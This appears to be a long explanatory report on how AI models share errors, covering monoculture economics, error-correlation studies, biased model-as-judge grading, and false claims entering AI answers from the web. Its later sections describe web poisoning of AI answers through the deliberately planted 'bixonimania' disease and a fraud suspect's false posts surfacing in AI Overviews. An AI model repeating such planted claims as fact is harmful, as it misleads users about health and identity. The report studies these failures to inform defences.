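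ChatGPT and the API have a lower H than the imaginary pair, but their errors are more strongly correlated. Their results imply a correlation of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the pair. Their H is lower because they made more errors, which lowers the maximum possible H. That maximum is 20 for two products that are each wrong 5% of the time, but it was only about 4.8 for ChatGPT and the API.

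Bommasani and colleagues calculate H by dividing the rate at which all systems fail together by the product of their individual failure rates, so that high average accuracy doesn't hide the people whom every system fails. But H can rise even when users are better off. Suppose two independent products, each wrong 20% of the time, both switch to one shared model that is wrong 3% of the time. The rate at which both fail drops from 4% to 3%, but H rises from 1 to about 33.

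Products can also have a high H without sharing a component. Suppose 90% of the questions on a test are so easy that no product gets them wrong, and every product has an even chance of failing each of the other 10%. Each product is then wrong 5% of the time, both members of a pair are wrong 2.5% of the time, and H is 10, even though the products err independently on every question.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that measured correlation between models' errors depends heavily on how much agreement is expected from independent models. They analyzed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they accounted for each question's difficulty in calculating expected agreement, much of the apparent excess correlation vanished, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own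 mistakes. When they included only OpenAI's models, questions that the whole family got wrong looked hard, so the family seemed to have no excess correlation. The excess reappeared as they added other developers' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of joint failure, so analysts always have to choose what counts as independence.

Shared errors affect a user who relies on a second opinion in the same way, whatever their cause. On the imaginary test, the second product is wrong half the time when the first one is, as it might be if the two shared a model. Someone choosing a remedy does need to know the cause, because switching to another supplier can fix errors that come from shared weights but may not help with a question that is hard for every model.

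### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. This harm can occur in normal times, not only in the unusual conditions that threaten a field planted with a single crop.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but unknown to them. A firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator, and the two firms' evaluators make independent errors. Or it can buy a more accurate algorithmic ranking, but the vendor gives every customer the same one. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

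Kleinberg and Raghavan tried several ways of generating imperfect rankings. In the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates that it puts in the wrong order. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the best one comes first in 57% of the human rankings and 60% of the algorithm's. The firms then get these values on average:

| What the firms use | Firm with the algorithm | Firm with a human | Total |
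|---|---|---|---|
| Both use humans | – | 1.241 | 2.483 |
| One uses each | 1.277 | 1.229 | 2.505 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 | – | 2.472 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whether its rival uses a human evaluator (1.277 against 1.241) or the algorithm (1.236 against 1.229). Both therefore adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, while a separate evaluator would give her another chance. In this example, she goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver has good reason to use it.

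Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, some range of accuracy produces this result whatever the candidates are worth and however good the human evaluators are. The range can be narrow. In the example, both firms gain from sharing once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. The losses can also be small. In one case, sharing reduces total welfare by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing has no effect, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan conclude that monoculture isn't always harmful.

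*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) sets a limit on the damage. (This Kleinberg is Robert, while the 2021 author is Jon.) It proves that when no firm can gain by changing its own ranking, the people hired are worth at least half as much as under the best possible combination of choices. The result holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings.

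The proof starts with the candidates whom the firms would hire under that best combination. If firms earlier in the queue have hired candidates who account for at least half of the total value, the market already has that value. Otherwise, firms could get most of the total value by switching rankings. No firm gains by switching, so they must be doing about as well now.

Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but a guarantee of half still allows a serious loss, and we can infer little about ordinary markets from a worst-case limit. The guarantee also assumes that each ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. It weakens gradually as rankings become more biased, and if bias is unrestricted, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

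### Who gains when firms share

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, considered applicants as well as employers. In their model, each applicant's score is their true value plus a random error, and many firms either share one score per applicant or each produce their own. There are fewer jobs than applicants and every job gets filled, so the same number of applicants go without a job in both cases. Sharing scores affects which applicants those are and where the others work.

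When firms share a score, an applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can pick their favourite. Everyone who finds a job gets their first choice, so applicants gain on average. When firms score separately, an applicant needs only one high score to get an offer. If very large scoring errors are rare, an applicant's highest score becomes a reliable guide to their true value as the number of firms grows, and together the firms hire almost only the best people. Firms are therefore worse off when they share a score. So are some strong applicants, who are more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to end up with no job. Sending more applications improves a person's chances only when firms score separately, so sharing removes an unfair advantage for people who can afford the fees.

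Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having 20 language models rate real résumés for real job descriptions. As predicted, when all firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better, and the firms hired fewer of the people whom human raters considered the best. However, firms did best when each used one of the developers' latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. Accuracy mattered more than variety in this experiment, though it was a small one, with human ratings for only 450 résumé-job pairs.

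The fullest reply to the critics is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), whose second author also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Hedden and Raghavan point out that comparisons between one model and many usually assume that the many err independently, which neither people nor algorithms do. They also argue that a single system can contain variety. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, they compared firms that shared one estimate of each candidate, firms with separate estimates, and firms that all used the average of those separate estimates. The shared average did best, closely followed by the separate estimates. Averaging works only if somebody can collect all the estimates, which they admit may be impractical.

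The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is about learning over time. Suppose people choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who share all their information may abandon it and never gather the evidence that would correct them. Separate groups each have their own chance to avoid this mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option. Health advice could go wrong in this way if every assistant recommended the same remedy and few people tried another. But some people ignore recommendations, and many online platforms test options that seem less promising, which may be enough to reveal the error.

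### From hiring to factual answers

The hiring results are hard to apply to AI answers mainly because two firms can't hire the same person, while ten products can all give the same correct birthday. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, sharing hurts because the firm that hires second has to go further down the same list. Products don't have this problem. If ten products with an error rate of 5% all switch to a shared model with a rate of 4%, they will give a fifth fewer wrong answers in total, as one would expect from a more accurate model.

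The benefit that Peng and Garg found doesn't apply here either, because it comes from applicants having several job offers to choose from, and a reader gains nothing from ten copies of the same right answer. The supply of right answers also isn't fixed, so the number of failures can vary. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their defence of sharing is weaker in such cases. Their example is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that shared a ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

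Part of the experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much the fixed number of jobs matters. When 20 firms used different models and each simply interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had all used the same ranking, they would have picked the same quarter, and the other 75% would have got no interviews.

AI companies have incentives similar to those of the firms in the hiring model. Each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself and ignores the effect on its rival. Similarly, a company that switches to the most popular AI model may improve its own answers, but people who used its product to check a rival's lose an independent opinion. Neither company suffers that loss, so companies may share models more than their users would want.

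The assumption that evaluators are independent is much less realistic for AI products than for people, since different developers train their models on much of the same text. The assumption that candidates have one true order suits factual questions better than hiring, because a poet has only one date of birth, while people can reasonably disagree about which candidate is best.

Sharing a model also makes some faults easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect when every decision comes from one algorithm. A supplier whose model runs in ten products can similarly learn from complaints about all of them, and one repair can eventually reach every product. With ten separate models, ten developers would have to notice and correct the fault. But a shared error may draw fewer complaints because no other product contradicts it.

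Using different models also has a drawback. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* raises the concern that equally accurate models can treat the same person very differently. Two patients with the same symptoms could get conflicting advice just because they use different apps, and neither would know which to believe.

For factual answers, much depends on whether people check. Suppose a user asks two products the same question and can recognise the right answer, perhaps because the code runs or the date matches a birth certificate. She fails to get the right answer only if both products are wrong.

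| Models behind the two products | A single answer is wrong | Both answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, each wrong 10% of the time, independent | 10% | 1% |
| Two models, each wrong 10% of the time, r = 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| One better model, wrong 4% of the time, same answer in both | 4% | 4% |

A user who asks only once is better off with the shared model, but one who checks the answer is better off with two separate models only if the correlation between the models' errors is below one third.

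## Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying a second model from another developer makes errors somewhat more independent, but less than one might expect. In the last example, two separate models beat one better shared model only if the correlation between their errors was below one third. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this correlation among 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy tests, it averaged 0.53 for two models from the same developer and 0.46 for two from different developers. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

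All four figures are above one third, and using models from different developers lowered the correlation only slightly. But the figures do not measure how often two wrong answers match, which also affects how useful a second opinion is.

### How often wrong answers match

Kim and colleagues studied this with far more models. They used two sets of multiple-choice answers, one from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and one from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

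| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two, so a customer might well have bought one to check the other.

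In their résumé experiment, each of the 20 models rated 1,800 résumé-job pairs. Where a human rating existed, the researchers subtracted it from the model's rating to get the model's error. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because a person who rates a résumé too harshly makes every model look too generous.

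Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different base architectures, gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with another 7.6. On HELM, the increase for sharing a company was only 2.2 points, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.6 points more often.

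On HELM, the most accurate models' mistakes matched most, even when different companies had made the models. Most customers choose among the best models, so a second opinion from another one is less useful as a check.

### Whether better models are more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their measure, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent:

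κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To get c_obs, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages these sums over all questions. For questions with n options, the expected agreement, c_exp, is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option.

Suppose two models are each right half the time on four-option questions and are always certain of their answers. If they were independent, they would agree on a third of the questions (0.25 + 0.25/3). If they actually agree on 60%, κ is 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

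Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers checked whether hard questions explained the trend, but similarity was only slightly higher on those questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same error. Suppose 5% of the questions on a four-option test have a wrong key, and two models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the false options. If each model knows 60% of the answers, the pair will match on 37% of their joint errors. If each knows 90%, this rises to 78%, because most of their joint errors are then correct answers that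 the key marks wrong. CAPA would rise from 0.03 to 0.28 in the same example.

Five per cent may be too high for a real test, and a smaller share would have a smaller effect. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and models may choose them for the same reasons students do. Both studies calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally tempting, so they probably overstate how much the models themselves have in common.

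### People whom every system failed

Competing AI services failed the same people before language models were widespread. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed records from 2020 to 2022 of commercial services that recognised spoken commands, read emotions from faces or judged whether a review was positive. It covered eleven datasets and compared three competing services for each task, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu.

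On a set of spoken digits, the three services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. In every dataset, the services all failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Switching between the services would not help someone whose speech none of them understood.

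Improvements rarely helped the people whom every service failed. From 2020 to 2021, Amazon's error rate on one set of reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points. It correctly judged 78 reviews that all three services had previously got wrong, but it newly misjudged 78 others that both rivals also got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three got wrong did not change. On average, only 10% of a service's improvement was on inputs that both rivals got wrong, although such inputs made up 27% of those it could have improved on.

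Toups and colleagues also compared how models and dermatologists diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. The dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than the models' did. So replacing models with people doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

### Models that check other models

Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested how well this works by treating one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

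In a separate test, Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models to mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. All nine judges tended to favour models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company would reduce this bias only if that judge also made different mistakes.

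A common remedy is to use a panel of models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The panel was therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (nine divided by the overlap factor in the earlier variance formula, 1 + (k − 1)r). At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%.

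All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items. They were right on 290 and gave the same wrong label on the other 29, so a unanimous verdict was wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings, which would be less of a problem with a date or a drug dose.

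Models can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three models that diagnosed pupils' mistakes in 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions. Corrected for chance, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the diagnoses that human raters had settled on was 0.52 to 0.60. A company that looked only at the agreement between models would have overestimated how well they diagnosed the mistakes.

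### Forecasts and the people who read them

Shared errors would matter more if people absorbed them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this among users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and he describes the three models as a single oracle with noise. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when he left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

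That conclusion is too strong, because any two forecasters' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two people independently pick random numbers between 40% and 60% for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.99. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters, but this comparison means little unless the earlier research used the same measure on similar questions. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

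To test whether people had picked up the models' biases, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, as expected when new information arrives. After accounting for this, he found no statistically significant pull towards the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it can't rule one out.

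The design was also unlikely to find much of an effect. Spiro took the later set of human forecasts from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, and compared them with models released after those forecasts were made. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. People who seldom make forecasts might defer to a model more readily.

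Spiro also compared the kinds of events that people and models misjudged. Before ChatGPT, human biases across five subjects already correlated strongly with those of the models (0.87). On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of an event by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, so a person who consults one could have their own mistake confirmed. However, five subjects are very few, and the correlation fell to −0.28 for later questions, a change that could be due to chance.

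### Questions without ready-made answers

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which give models a fixed set of wrong answers. If the models that invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation had chosen from four options, some of their errors might well have matched. Models can also favour a particular answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a preference among 24 models by reordering the options, but the result depended mainly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

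Multiple-choice tests can also hide failures that all the models share. Chen put 79 graduate-level science questions to a large pool of models, both with and without options. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 50 models guessed at random among four options, the chance of all of them missing a question would be less than one in a million. Chen used five models to grade the written answers, so errors shared by the graders could have affected the count.

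Chen found joint failures in maths and programming too. In a larger pool of 67 models, which included GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, every model failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models had predicted about 2%. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same 5. These numbers are small, and a few of the failures could be grading mistakes. An earlier version of Chen's grader had misjudged Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

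These models are much newer than those in the 2025 studies, although GPT-6 and Gemini 4 have since replaced some of them. The results suggest that multiple-choice tests overstate how often wrong answers match but understate how often every model fails. Chen counted a joint failure whenever all the models failed, even when their answers differed, so a user who compared products could notice some of these failures.

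Different models sometimes invent the same thing even when they have no options to choose from. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined the names of nonexistent crates, or software packages, that models produced when writing code in the Rust language. Among the invented names that involved modules, which are components of Rust programs, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the rest. The researchers suspect that gaps in the training data lead different models to the same confusions about modules, while other inventions depend more on the model and the task.

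*HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual questions, measured how often two models fabricated answers to the same questions. The overlap was 65.8% for two DeepSeek models and 66.8% for two versions of Grok 4, but often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5 also fabricated answers less often, which tends to reduce overlap even if its errors are no more independent. The low figures therefore don't contradict the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. The overlap also doesn't show whether the models fabricated the same answers.

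### Choosing a second model

Whether a second model comes from a different developer is a weak guide to how useful it will be. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. They read the models' verdicts with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

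The benefit was so small because joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. A less accurate partner may accept more false statements, which can cancel the gain from its different background. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so testing a particular pair would be better than relying on the developers' names.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to pick dissimilar models without a graded test. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran pairs of answers through a compression program, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. Two answers that share more patterns compress better together. They adjusted for the answers' length and the characters used, then compared the results with the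 models' errors on ten other tests, some of which required a number or a short answer.

Models whose answers had fewer patterns in common also tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted shared errors less well. When groups of five models voted, the groups chosen for dissimilar patterns gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally accurate groups chosen at random.

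Asking another model is still usually better than asking the same one again. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gpt-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, but 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. With three votes each, the group of different models was right about 2.7 percentage points more often than the single model. This advantage depended on the models being about equally good. Across all possible groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote on the harder test was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

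## How false claims enter from the web and return to it

Buying a second model from another developer offers little protection against a false claim that both models get from the same web page. People may then publish the false answer, and other products can find and cite it.

### From a question to a few pages

Before a product can use a page, a search engine has to index it. Programs called crawlers follow links and copy the pages they find, and the index records the words and subjects on each page. A new page can enter an index within hours or days, but its text usually takes months to reach a model's weights, because a developer has to collect the text, train a model on it and release the model.

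When a user asks a question, the product first determines whether to search the web. If it does search, software (often the model itself) turns the question into one or more queries. "My eyelids look pink and I'm at a screen all day" might become "pink eyelids causes" and "eyelid discolouration blue light". The user's wording affects the results, so someone who mentions screens will get different pages from someone who mentions hay fever.

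The search system then ranks the indexed pages by how well each one matches the query, comparing either words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Most systems also use signs of quality, such as links from other sites or the standing of the publisher. The product passes the top few pages to the model.

The model can write from the retrieved web pages, from what it learned in training, or from both. If the two conflict, it may follow either. If it learned nothing about the subject in training, it has no knowledge that could contradict the pages. The product then adds links to some of the pages, but a linked page doesn't always support the sentence next to the link.

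None of these steps determines whether a page is true. The quality signals are only a proxy for accuracy, and a false page on a respected site can score well on all of them.

### Why rare terms are easy to capture

Suppose 1,000 pages discuss conjunctivitis, a common eye inflammation, and 10 of them contain the same false claim. If a product picked five of the pages at random, it would get at least one false page about 5% of the time and a majority of false pages less than once in 100,000 attempts. Now suppose someone makes up a disease and publishes four pages about it. Every page a product can find under that name is false, so the model has nothing to compare them with.

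Real products rank pages instead of picking them at random, which may make the problem worse. A page about an invented term matches a query for that term perfectly, and there is no better page to rank above it. Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable material online a data void. Corrections are scarce too, because doctors don't write articles to deny a disease they have never heard of. Searches for the names of new products, obscure companies and private people often turn up little reliable material for the same reason.

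### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, filled such a void on purpose. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that she wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in chatbot answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She chose the name because it sounded ridiculous. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026), any doctor should have known that no eye condition would be called a "mania", which is a psychiatric term.

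In early 2024 the team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the story in Nature in April 2026, and most other accounts draw on that report.

The papers were openly fake. Their lead author, from a university that doesn't exist, was named Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which roughly means "lying loser". One paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. At least one stated that it was entirely made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

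The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its funding. Some jokes take a little more knowledge to spot. The paper assigns participants to skin types Q to Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI, and its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which range from green to red. Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles, including two dated 2023, before the team had published the word.

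Within weeks, several chatbots were describing the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it. Perplexity, an AI search engine, put its prevalence at one person in 90,000. That figure isn't in the second paper. It might have come from the other paper or from the blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", or Perplexity's model might have fabricated it.

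The answers depended on the question. Smithsonian magazine notes that some testers asked about bixonimania by name, while others asked about eyelid discolouration and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms in her own tests, the first answers were conjunctivitis and allergies. The invented disease came up only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Someone with pink eyelids would probably not have heard of it after a single question, but might have if they were worried and kept asking.

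Answers also changed over time, but did not always improve. In March 2026, ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was probably "made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific", but a few days later it described the disease as real, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. La Nación quotes later answers from two other products that were more hedged but still suggested the condition was gaining recognition. Copilot wrote that it was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity called it an emerging term.

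Google responded that it had always been open about the limits of generative AI and that Gemini advises people to consult professionals on medical matters. OpenAI said its products had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Neither company explained in its reply how the invented disease got into the answers.

### What the dates reveal

Many retellings give the impression that the fake papers fooled the chatbots. The order of events shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

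| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot describes it as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First fake paper appears |
| 6 May 2024 | Second fake paper appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites the second paper |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes its report |
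| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second paper |

The date of Copilot's answer comes from Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, a weaker source than the others. If the date is right, the answer appeared 13 days before the first paper, when the blog posts were probably the only material online. The disease would then have reached a chatbot's answer without any scientific paper, although Osmanovic Thunström had expected the posts to be too few to matter.

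The early answers probably came from live web search, because a model released by mid-April could hardly have learned a word in training that first appeared in mid-March. Osmanovic Thunström, however, describes the experiment mainly in terms of training data, particularly Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use. Answers from 2025 and 2026 could have come from search, from the model's weights or from both. The simplest way to find out would have been to repeat the questions with search switched off.

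Models may have partly made up some early answers about bixonimania, like the descriptions of imaginary concepts in *PhantomBench*. If a tester asked what bixonimania was, and perhaps mentioned blue light, a model that had read nothing about it could still have given a confident answer. An answer that names bixonimania when the user described only symptoms is much better evidence that the model had read about it, because a model is very unlikely to come up with that word by chance.

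Products from four companies repeated the claim, but they may not have run on four unrelated models. Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, so its agreement with ChatGPT could partly reflect a shared model. But Gemini, which runs on Google's own model, attributed the disease to the same cause. Products built on different models can evidently agree because they share a source. The published accounts report single answers, not rates, so they don't show how many ordinary users were misled.

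### The article that cited the joke

The claim then moved from the chatbots' answers and the preprint server into Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. One sentence in their Cureus article describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, with research on the mechanism under way. The reference list gives the second fake paper's full title, which ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design".

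The article reports that patients with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day at a screen, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. A disease caused by screens fits that finding, so the sentence was easy to overlook. It may have come from an AI tool, a search for recent papers or another article. Anyone who had read the cited paper as far as the "very made-up participants" would have known not to use it.

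Cureus retracted the article after Nature contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), refers to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and to a loss of confidence in the work's "accuracy or provenance". The authors disagreed with the retraction. Eleven days later, Preprints.org withdrew the second fake paper because of its fabricated content (*Withdrawn*, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). The paper had been online for 23 months.

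Osmanovic Thunström believes the Cureus article led the models to present the disease as real more confidently, because it mentioned the disease by name in a peer-reviewed journal. That would complete a loop in which a false claim goes from the web to a human author and returns in a more credible source. Her explanation is plausible because search systems favour reputable publishers. But she doesn't compare answers from before and after the article, and Copilot's answers had already sounded certain seven months earlier.

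News reports and an encyclopedia entry now identify bixonimania as a hoax, and several chatbots began giving corrected answers after Nature's report. Most false claims about obscure subjects will never get that much attention.

### A false identity

People can lose money when someone falsely uses a well-known name. In 2026, US federal prosecutors charged an Oregon man and an 18-year-old alleged accomplice with wire fraud. They allege that since February 2022 the man had been meeting women through dating apps, posing either as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, or as a rich Swiss property investor. The accomplice allegedly played his financial adviser. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that investigators have identified 26 victims, who lost about $1.3 million in investments that didn't exist. The league and the team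 told the FBI that they had never employed the man.

Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to court documents quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, his false claims on social media led search engines and AI to "occasionally" identify him as a real 49ers player. The Los Angeles Times found that he had also posted screenshots of a Google AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team.

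The women followed the usual advice and checked his story elsewhere, but the AI answer repeated claims that came from the man himself, so it wasn't an independent check. Asking a second assistant might not have helped if it had drawn on the same material. By posting the screenshots, he also put Google's answer back online as apparent proof of the claim it was based on.

These are allegations, and no court had convicted either of the accused when the reports appeared. The word "occasionally" suggests that many searches gave no such answer. The reports also don't establish how many victims saw an AI answer or how much it influenced them, and the alleged scheme used many other props, including fake bank balances and a filmed contract signing.

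### AI-written pages as sources

AI text sometimes returns to the web in a screenshot, but more often companies and individuals publish whole articles that a model wrote. Search engines index these articles, and other AI products retrieve them. A reader who follows a citation to such an article finds what looks like an independent source.

In 2025 Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited for about 29,000 queries on subjects such as health and money. It classified about 10% of the cited pages as AI-written. That figure is a rough indication at best, because such detectors miss some AI text and flag some human writing, and the company benefits from interest in the subject. An AI-written page also isn't necessarily false, particularly if a knowledgeable person edited it.

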